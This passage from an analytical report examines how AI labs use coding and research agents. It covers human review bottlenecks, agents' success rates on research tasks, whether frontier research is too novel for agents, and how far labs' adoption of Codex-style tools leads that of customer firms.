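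Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long staff would need to read everything their agents write. Non-technical employees would need half of the working week. Hochstein explains that the estimate uses the average number of tokens that agents produce per session. At an illustrative reading speed of 250 words a minute, half of a 40-hour week is enough time to read about 300,000 words, roughly the length of three novels. Nobody needs to read all of it, but deciding what to skip also takes some attention.

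The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown to more than 3,500 people. Inc. Russia reports a 16% rise even among technical staff who don't manage anyone, which suggests that when people produce work faster, they have more to agree on.

Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent uses almost no computing power, so the lab mainly loses time on work that depends on the answer. An hour's wait matters a lot if the agent's question is holding up a training run, but it may not matter at all if the agent is tidying a dashboard.

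### Why another agent may add nothing

A made-up example shows how human attention can limit output. Suppose each agent works on a task for 30 minutes and then needs a person to spend ten minutes reading the result, judging it and giving the next instruction. The person has six hours a day for this, and the agents finish at evenly spaced times.

| Agents per person | Results checked per day | Share of session time each agent spends waiting |
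|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 18 | 25% |
| 4 | 36 | 25% |
| 8 | 36 | 63% |
| 15 | 36 | 80% |

The waiting time includes the ten minutes in which the person deals with the result. With one agent, the person has nothing to do for most of the day. Four agents fill the person's time exactly, because the first finishes again by the time the person has dealt with the other three. A fifth agent only lengthens the queue, because the person has no time to check more results. If an agent works for *w* minutes and its result needs *r* minutes of attention, one person can keep up with 1 + *w*/*r* agents.

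In this example, one person runs 15 agents, almost four times as many as they can keep up with, so the agents wait 80% of the time. Anthropic's figure could have a similar cause, or it could come from people who were in meetings or who started sessions on a whim and forgot about them, which is easy when use is free. The waiting share alone therefore doesn't prove that attention is limiting useful output.

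The person can get more done by giving agents longer tasks. If each task takes an hour and the result still takes ten minutes to check, the person can keep up with seven agents, and each result represents twice as much work. More capable models make this possible, provided that checking time doesn't grow in proportion to task length. The person could also check only half the results. Output would double to 72 results a day, but 36 would go unread, and if one in 20 contained a serious mistake, almost two mistakes would get through every day.

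Output at Anthropic has grown fast despite limited human attention. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of commits (saved sets of changes to code) per engineer rose about 5.1 times, according to Financial Express. If engineers had given each commit as much attention as before, they would have spent about 5.1 times as long checking. That is possible for someone who used to spend an hour a day on it, but someone who spent two would need more than ten. Most likely engineers had more time for checking because they no longer typed the code, and also checked each commit less thoroughly or left some of the checking to Claude.

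### Code review

This limit is easiest to see in code review. In most software teams, a colleague reads each pull request before it merges. Agents have sped up the writing, but colleagues read about as fast as before. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. By October, Wilmers and colleagues already described human attention in general as the bottleneck.

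Anthropic's main remedy is an automated reviewer. Before a change can merge, a version of Claude checks it for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

That result is useful because the company's own engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool would have added to their checks. But it would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs. The result also doesn't show how many false alarms the tool raises, and engineers have to spend attention on those. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots, while a human reviewer would tend to make different mistakes.

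Staff may also check less carefully once the automated reviewer proves reliable. A professor at Drexel University, quoted by Inc. Russia, warns that when an AI system works well for months, the person checking it learns that checks rarely change anything. That person may then miss the occasional serious error but still be responsible for it.

Software developers are trying other ways to save attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on a survey of developers and follows it with evidence from interviews. In the survey, 79% used AI to help them understand pull requests or guide their review, a quarter used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention, and between 13% and 23% let it produce review comments on its own. But AI comments need checking too, and 89% checked whether those on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.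 Interviews suggested that developers often turned to AI reviewers because they had too many pull requests, rather than AI reviewers causing the excess.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source code of 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers, and uses human review as a rough measure of attention. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, a minimum because much AI use leaves none. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI use was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

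Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. The rate of human review was lowest for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, and fell below 30% in the full sample. But people had reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of the difference reflects who these contributors are. Labs may also review the private code that trains their models more carefully than the code they publish.

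### A software company that set out to double output

Human attention can run short outside the labs too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company also paid for coding tools without token limits, so it pushed AI use much harder than most firms, and the paper treats its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

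The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. The announcement changed little. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. To separate this from company-wide trends, He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times at the level of use reached by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Still, the slow rise fits the idea that people need months to change how they work, even when the tools are free and their boss wants them to move quickly.

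Over the same period, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 | Change |
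|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 | 1.7 times |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 | 9 times |

The number of pull requests with written comments rose only slightly more than the number of reviewers, as we would expect if each person had a fixed amount of attention. He and colleagues found the same pattern for the median reviewer, who commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. AI tools filled much of the gap, as the share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

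The company therefore got around the limit by reviewing less code, and its code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures can miss bugs that surface months later and code that works but is hard to change. Among the changes that people did review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

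### Whether attention limits labs more, or only sooner

The evidence from this company suggests that labs mostly reach the limit of human attention sooner, because they use agents more. In April 2026, its developers each used about $856 of Claude Code a month. By early summer, OpenAI's median researcher was using around $150 a day, or about $3,000 a month at customer prices. The measures differ, but reviewers at the software company were overloaded at a much lower level of use than OpenAI reached a few months later. Most firms use AI far less than either company. Earlier obstacles, such as lack of expertise, still hold them back, and they will probably run short of attention later.

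Human attention may also limit labs more than ordinary firms. Labs' research staff direct far more agents than other employees do, and some of what those agents produce is hard to check. Tests can show that a web page loads, but an experiment can run without errors and still give a misleading result. Skipping reviews is also risky because errors in the code that trains a model or guards its weights can do serious damage. Staff at OpenAI also have to answer urgent alerts from its monitors.

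Labs do have some advantages in dealing with this limit. They can use their newest models as reviewers before customers can, and train future models on the mistakes those reviewers miss. Much of their code is also fairly new. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI use raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A bank with 30-year-old systems may need longer to check its agents' work, because fewer people still understand the code.

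Labs can also hire more people to supervise agents. Anthropic tripled its staff in a year, according to NDTV, and its hiring managers now emphasize autonomy and judgment more than specific technical skills. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of its new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. This gives the company more people who can judge an agent's work now, but fewer may learn to do so. In the August 2025 study, Anthropic described a related "paradox of supervision", in which checking Claude's code takes the same skills that people lose when Claude writes it for them. One senior engineer said they could use AI well because they had learned to program "the hard way" and already knew what the answer should look like.

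## Whether frontier research is too novel for AI assistants to help

Some researchers have doubted that agents can do useful work in the part of AI development that matters most. Language models do best on tasks that resemble their training data, while frontier research means doing something nobody has done before. Labs also keep their newest methods secret, so no public paper or codebase describes them. If this view is right, lab staff could use agents all day for scripts, dashboards and web pages but get no help with the work that makes models better. Heavy use of AI would then be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

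### The argument from training data

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran computer vision at Tesla, made this argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had just written nanochat, a compact program that trains a small chatbot from scratch, and had found coding agents "net unhelpful" for it. He said agents did well on boilerplate because the internet is full of examples of it. But nanochat had an unusual structure, and its parts had to fit together precisely (Karpathy, quoted in Willison 2025). He also said that models' weakness at code nobody had written before was one reason he expected AI to take longer than some forecasts suggested.

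Patel suggested that published papers probably already described the techniques Karpathy was adding to nanochat. If so, the agents failed at fitting known techniques into an unfamiliar program, which is much more common than inventing new ones. The novelty argument would then apply to most of a research team's code, because even a small experiment usually changes a training program in a way nobody has tried. METR's 2025 trial seemed to support this view at the time, because experienced developers in it worked more slowly with AI tools.

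Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In early 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as Willison reports, and credited newer models that could keep going through long tasks. He told the investment firm Sequoia in an interview that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent, according to Dubach's article *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. By March he had released autoresearch, a project in which an agent repeatedly changes a program, tests it and keeps the changes that help. A person still sets the goal in each case, so he may still doubt that agents can choose good research goals.

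In March 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, trusted AI to code experiments but would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". It could do in a weekend the coding that used to take him a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. A year earlier, he had typed all his code by hand, without even autocomplete.

### Which parts of AI research are new

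Testing the argument means separating the new parts of AI research from the routine ones, and ordinary job descriptions are too vague for this. For example, Epoch AI notes that O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, lists tasks for computer scientists such as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software". Three Epoch researchers, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, published a more detailed taxonomy in June 2026, according to a summary by Envisioning. It divides AI research into six phases. The last column below is a rough judgement of how new the work usually is, and is not part of the taxonomy.

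| Phase | What it covers | How new the work usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Mostly new, because the choice depends on results nobody has yet |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | New for ideas, less so for specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets | Mixed: much standard code, but also private systems with few public equivalents |
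| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Mostly familiar, but at an unusual scale |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Familiar methods, sometimes applied to surprising results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Mostly familiar |

Suppose a team thinks better training data would improve its next model more than extra computing power would. It decides to spend a month on the idea, designs a rule for scoring documents, builds a filter that applies the rule, and runs two small training runs, one with the filter and one without. Then it checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain and writes up the result. An agent whose training data included thousands of filters could probably build this one, but it could not learn from that data whether the idea was worth a month of work.

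OpenAI has sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by these phases. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure made up most of the agents' output. By August, according to OpenAI's September report, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens. This fits the novelty argument, although counting tokens understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while its code may take hundreds of thousands of tokens.

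The same report contains evidence against the argument. Use of agents grew faster among researchers than in OpenAI's other teams, but if the novelty argument were right, research should have seen the smallest gains. Agents were also good at finding faults in OpenAI's private research infrastructure, which public training data can hardly cover. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

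Agents can handle private code because they learn about a company's systems as they work. Private code is still harder for them because they start without that knowledge.

### How often agents succeed at research tasks

OpenAI's data on success rates show more directly which kinds of work agents can do. For the September report, an AI classifier read researchers' sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. According to OpenAI's November update, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

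Success also varies widely by kind of task. The table combines figures from the report, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of task | Closest phase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Several | 72% |
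| Communication | Communicate | 69% |
| Analysis | Analyse | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Build | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Run | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | Build | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | Build | 25% |

Novelty explains this pattern poorly. A training run for an unreleased model is equally new to the agent that launches it and the agent that monitors it, but the success rate is 35% for launching and 79% for monitoring. Monitoring is probably easier because an agent can read logs for known signs of trouble, while launching a run requires getting many settings right in the lab's own software. Code that serves models has to be fast and correct across many chips. Karpathy had complained that agents make mistakes in code where everything must be precisely arranged, and that part of his complaint still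 holds.

The table has no rows for the most novel phases of research, deciding what to work on and coming up with ideas. Researchers seldom delegate these, and the figures cover only tasks given to an agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in agents' success rate may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The rate would rise even without better models if researchers stopped delegating tasks that agents fail at, and it would understate the models' improvement if researchers began delegating harder ones.

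The September figures also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If researchers gave agents 100 long tasks and the agents succeeded at 28 of the 80 that the classifier could judge, the published success rate would be 35%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 48%. Open-ended research is especially likely to end without a clear success or failure, so this exclusion probably removes many of the tasks that the novelty argument is about.

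People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months or so to July 2026. The report doesn't separate short reminders, such as to use a different dataset, from rescues. OpenAI describes the November rates as success by agents on their own, so they may already exclude tasks where someone stepped in. Halving the 35% to account for interventions could therefore count the same problem twice.

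Even so, researchers at OpenAI think that agents help. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The poll seems designed to check whether the model meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A model meets that threshold if, compared with what researchers had in 2024, it helps them about as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is the first model OpenAI has released that meets it, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The poll was small, and because engineers mostly build what others have designed, it is stronger evidence that agents help with programming than that they help with ideas.

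### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the key ideas behind its recent models came from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, credited people with every key idea in GPT-6 Astra. But according to Infobae, they said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

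Researchers in two other areas, post-training (the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour) and safety monitoring, still credited people with every idea they named for both models. These answers depend on memory and on what each person counts as a key idea. People may also underrate the help they got, just as someone can talk a problem through with a colleague and later remember the solution as their own.

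Some of the researchers said agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas and results are worth pursuing. They also complained of low-quality output that needed close review before anyone used it in larger experiments. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, one pretraining researcher thought he still judged ideas better than the agents did but was not at all sure this would last.

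### Tests of research judgement

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement with records of its researchers' work with Claude. It used the 129 moments mentioned earlier when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, from sessions between January and March 2026. Anthropic showed a model only the part of the session before the mistake and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Anthropic found that its best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and that Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

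Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had judged badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a good one. In those cases the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it wasn't simply favouring Claude.

Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how often researchers would have to choose badly for a model to match them. If the researcher's choice is weak in a share *w* of moments, the model's suggestion is better in a share 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of all moments. That share reaches one half only when *w* is about 0.68. If a researcher chose badly one time in five, the model would do better about 29% of the time. The calculation treats every choice as either clearly weak or clearly strong, but most real decisions probably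 fall somewhere in between.

A model could still be a useful second opinion, since it often suggests a better step when a researcher is about to make a mistake. But researchers don't know at the time which of their decisions are mistakes, and always following the model's advice would replace many good decisions with worse ones.

Models do far better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training speed. Comparing the models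 is more informative because they all started from the same program.

Anthropic also gave agents an open research problem, which is closer to the novel work the argument is about. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of what people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers.

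Share of gap closed = (method's score − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom)

If the bottom were 60% and the top 80%, for example, a method that scored 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. Claude-powered agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

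The agents beat the researchers at an open problem, which suggests they can do more than reproduce their training data. But they had about ten times as many hours, assuming the two researchers worked normal weeks. People had also chosen the problem and created the scoring system, so the agents could tell after every experiment whether they were getting closer. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and a lab needs methods that work at that scale to improve its products.

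### An experiment without a score

A July 2026 paper by Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research with no score to improve. Two of its coauthors describe the work in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). The team chose two unpublished AI papers, asked the researchers who wrote them to write down their main research questions, and gave the questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and model use. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

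The agents did all the engineering, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. Kirgis's team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents had proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. The AI tools they used to review their drafts pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

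These failures differ somewhat from those the novelty argument predicts. The agents could come up with promising ideas that they had not simply copied, but they tested them badly and gave up too soon. A researcher who gets a discouraging result from artificial data would usually check whether the data was at fault before dropping the idea. Some of the paper's co-authors attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents fixed on an early approach and couldn't use feedback.

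Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress. They recruited collaborators with different views and reported the disagreements. One reader commented below the essay that the result depends on both the model and the program around it. That program handles the agent's time, budget and notes, and several of the failures were in those areas. A better program might fix them without a better model. The team got a similar result when it repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model.

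### Mathematics and the value of checking

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can produce something new. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved or made progress on ten open problems, including questions about how densely spheres can be packed in many dimensions. The tokens used to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol prices, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge also has a Lean version, which Anthropic used Claude to shorten from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

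These proofs weren't in any training data, so a lack of examples doesn't by itself stop a model from doing new work. Mathematicians still have to check that a formal statement in Lean matches the original problem, because a computer can't confirm this. OpenAI also tried Astra on other major problems without success.

When a model writes a wrong proof, a computer can quickly reject it and the model can try again. Kapoor and Narayanan think this kind of checking explains where agents have made fast progress. They expect quick gains in AI research too wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making existing systems more efficient. New training methods are harder to check, because a researcher may have to wait weeks for a large run to show whether an idea works, and an early result from a small run may mislead, as happened in Anthropic's supervision experiment.

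People also still choose which problems to try. After OpenAI published its list, the two leading models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Those models could evidently have found the proof earlier if someone had asked them the right question.

### Whether most progress is incremental

Anthropic accepts that people still choose the problems, but argues that this matters less than it seems because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, the company says, researchers make a system bigger, fix what breaks and try again, work that Claude now does well. So even if Claude never developed good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026,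 similarly assumes that AI research is largely optimising software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, much of which is software engineering.

How much this would speed up research depends on how much of the work is direction-setting. If people spend a share *d* of a project on direction-setting that agents can't speed up, and agents do the rest *k* times as fast, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (*d* + (1 − *d*)/*k*) times as fast. Anthropic suggests that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. The table compares 5% with a hypothetical 30%.

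| Share of direction-setting | Rest goes 3 times as fast | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 30% | 1.9 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |

The disagreement about direction-setting makes only a modest difference at a threefold speed-up, but a large one once agents become very fast. Anthropic gives no measurement behind its single-digit figure, and one would be hard to get because researchers make many small decisions while doing other work.

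OpenAI's success rates also suggest that agents are not yet good at some of this routine work. Agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at starting the next run and 29% at building the environments that train and test the model. Anthropic reports higher success for Claude, including the 76% on open-ended tasks in May, but the two companies' classifiers and tasks differ. According to Infobae, Anthropic's records show that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. A model leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. All of the work that Anthropic measured had some human supervision.

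Incremental work also needs judgement. When a training run fails, somebody has to choose which possible cause to look into first, and Anthropic's test of next steps covered choices like these. Models did much worse than researchers at the moments when the researchers chose well. Better choices save time in every project, not only in rare breakthroughs like the Transformer.

OpenAI's interviews also cast some doubt on the claim that new ideas matter only every few years. OpenAI's researchers could name key ideas behind both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in the same autumn. Those ideas were probably modest compared with the Transformer, and Anthropic could fairly call them incremental. But people supplied most of them, so at least some incremental progress still depends on human ideas.

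The best argument on Anthropic's side is that cheap experiments can make up for weaker judgement. Suppose a good researcher needs five attempts on average to find an idea that works, and an agent needs 20. If most of the cost of an attempt is the time spent writing code, and agents cut that to almost nothing, the agent's 20 attempts can cost less than the researcher's five. If most of the cost is computing power, the agent's approach costs about four times as much. Good judgement about what to test is therefore most valuable for the largest training runs, where a lab can make very few attempts. Anthropic already has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, which suggests that its researchers are short of ways to test ideas and choose between them.

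## How far labs are ahead of other firms

Measuring a lab's lead directly requires tracking use of the same tool inside and outside the lab. Johnston and colleagues did this with Codex up to 11 June 2026, covering personal accounts, organisations and OpenAI's own staff.

Most of their measures cover the previous 28 days. They measured breadth as the share of people using ChatGPT or Codex in that time who had used Codex at least once. They measured depth as the share of a group's output tokens from the two products that came from Codex. A 28-day window smooths out weekends and holidays, but it also blurs quick changes. If a department moved all its work to Codex in one day, the change would appear to take four weeks.

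| Measure, to 11 June 2026 | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Only 17.3% of the organisations' users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but they generated at least 63.3% of the tokens. On average, each produced at least eight times as many tokens as someone who used only ChatGPT. A firm's total token use can therefore make it look advanced even if most of its staff use AI only lightly.

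The last two rows show how people organise their work with agents. Two agents count as running at once if they work in separate threads and overlap for more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at once at some point in the week. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June had agents working for 2.5 hours that day, while those at the 99th percentile were recently averaging about 71 hours a day across many agents.

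### Engineers compared with engineers

OpenAI employs many more programmers than a typical customer, so part of the gap reflects the kind of work people do. To compare people in similar jobs, Johnston and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5 mini, to sort customers' workers by job title into groups such as engineers, analysts and lawyers. They could do this only for firms with good records, and the median firm among these had titles for 84.2% of its workers. For OpenAI's staff, they used the company's personnel data.

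Classifiers also labelled each request by type of task and type of user. In a small sample of employees, the classifier labelled more than 90% of engineers as developers, which suggests it works reasonably well. Another classifier estimated how long a skilled person would need for a task. On 1,000 competitive programming problems, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That is good enough to separate long tasks from short ones, but the estimates cover only personal accounts, so they can't show whether OpenAI's staff delegate longer tasks than customers do.

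The average engineer at a customer organisation generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex in June 2026, about five times the share at the start of the year. The average engineer at OpenAI generated 99%, according to OpenAI's June post summarising the paper. Outside OpenAI, the average was 15.2% for data and analytics staff and 1.9% for legal staff.

Codex's share of *all* the tokens that customers' engineers generated was much higher, at 88.3%. A made-up team of ten engineers shows how both figures can be right. Seven use only ChatGPT and generate 10 units of text each. The other three each generate 10 units with ChatGPT and 190 with Codex, so their Codex share is 95%. The average share across the ten engineers is only 28.5%, because seven don't use Codex. But Codex produces 570 of the team's 670 units, or 85%.

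The average per person is a better guide than total tokens to how far a typical engineer has changed their way of working. On that average, Codex produced 99% of tokens for OpenAI's engineers and 26.8% for customers' engineers, a gap of about 72 points. On total tokens, the gap can have been at most about 12 points, because customers' engineers had already reached 88.3%. Across OpenAI as a whole, Codex produced 99.8% of total tokens but a smaller share for the average worker, which OpenAI puts at more than 85%.

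### The lag in months

OpenAI published its curves with only a few dated values, so any reading of the lag is good to about a month at best.

| Level of use | OpenAI's staff | Customers' staff | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% of active users had used Codex in 28 days | Before August 2025 | June 2026 | At least 10 months |
| Average engineer at 27% of tokens | October or November 2025 (estimated) | June 2026 | 7–8 months |
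| Average engineer at 50% | December 2025 or January 2026 | Not by 11 June 2026 | More than 5 months |
| Average engineer at 90% | By March 2026 | Not by 11 June 2026 | More than 2 months |
| Average lawyer at 2% | January or February 2026 (estimated) | June 2026 | 4–5 months |

The first row combines two sources. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the share of organisational users on Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026. Roughly 40% of OpenAI's staff were already using it in August 2025, so that share must have passed 17% before then. Codex came out only in April 2025, so other organisations were 10 to 14 months behind, unless many OpenAI staff used it before release.

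Comparing only engineers gives a shorter lag because it removes most of the difference in occupations. OpenAI's post dates its engineers passing half to December, while its paper gives January. Neither gives a date for when they passed 27%. The average for all staff was still below 10% through August, and a straight line from there to half in December passes 27% in mid-October. If engineers' use instead followed an S-shaped curve, rising as steeply before December as it did afterwards, they passed 27% in November. Engineers were probably above the company average in August, so the true date could be somewhat earlier. These estimates are consistent with the broader remark by Johnston and colleagues that organisations in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI in the second half of 2025.

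The lag is probably longer at higher levels of adoption. On a standard S-curve, the log-odds of the share *s*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), rise by the same amount every month. Customers' engineers went from about 5.4% to 26.8% in a little over five months, which is a rise in log-odds of about 0.35 a month. At that pace they would have passed 50% in early September 2026, nearly nine months after OpenAI's engineers, and would reach 90% in March 2027, a year after them. Adoption among OpenAI's engineers rose about twice as steeply, from 50% in December to 90% by March. The projection for customers uses two data points and assumes that nothing changed after June, although better models and lower prices have arrived since then. It still suggests that customers were falling further behind even as their use grew rapidly.

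The estimate for lawyers is the least certain. Use among OpenAI's lawyers was "close to zero" in January and rose gradually at first, so it probably passed 2% within weeks. Use among customers' lawyers reached 2% by June, but that level is so low that the short lag is a poor guide to when they might reach 20%.

### OpenAI was slow too

OpenAI's engineers took about eight months after the release of Codex to do more than half of their AI work in it. The average employee had hardly begun by the end of August 2025. Legal, finance and recruiting staff passed the halfway mark around April 2026, a year after the release, so access to the tool clearly wasn't enough for fast adoption, even at the company that made it.

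Once those departments started, they went from about 20% to 75% within a month, during the company's training drive. The actual switch may have been faster, because the 28-day window spreads any sudden change over four weeks. In a July discussion published by OpenAI (2026), Drew Johnston, the paper's lead author, said that whole departments had switched in two or three weeks. He thought the agent had been able to do much of their work for a long time, but the teams had lacked a "champion" and a willingness to rethink how they worked and write down what people knew.

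If he is right, other firms could make the same jump whenever they choose to organise for it. But the product was also changing. Codex began as a command-line program, which few lawyers would want to use, and during the study OpenAI released Mac and Windows apps and an update for general office work. The engineers may have had a suitable tool before the lawyers did. If so, customers' lawyers got one only in spring 2026, and their employers are not to blame for some of their lag behind OpenAI's engineers.

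Johnston's experience fits the idea that the workplace matters more than the worker. He joined OpenAI in January 2026 from a job where he wrote and tested all his code by hand, and by July he hadn't written any by hand for a couple of months. But agents improved a lot over that winter, so he might have switched in his old job as well.

### Problems with the comparison

The Next Web points out that no independent party has verified OpenAI's usage figures. Still, counts from the company's logs are less prone to wishful thinking than survey answers, and the larger problems come from what OpenAI could not see.

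The most serious limitation is that the data cover only OpenAI's products. An engineer who writes all her code with Claude Code and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question counts as an active user who gives 0% of her work to an agent. There were probably many like her. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, on about 120,000 companies that use tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic received about three-quarters of these companies' spending on the two labs at the start of 2026 and roughly half by September.

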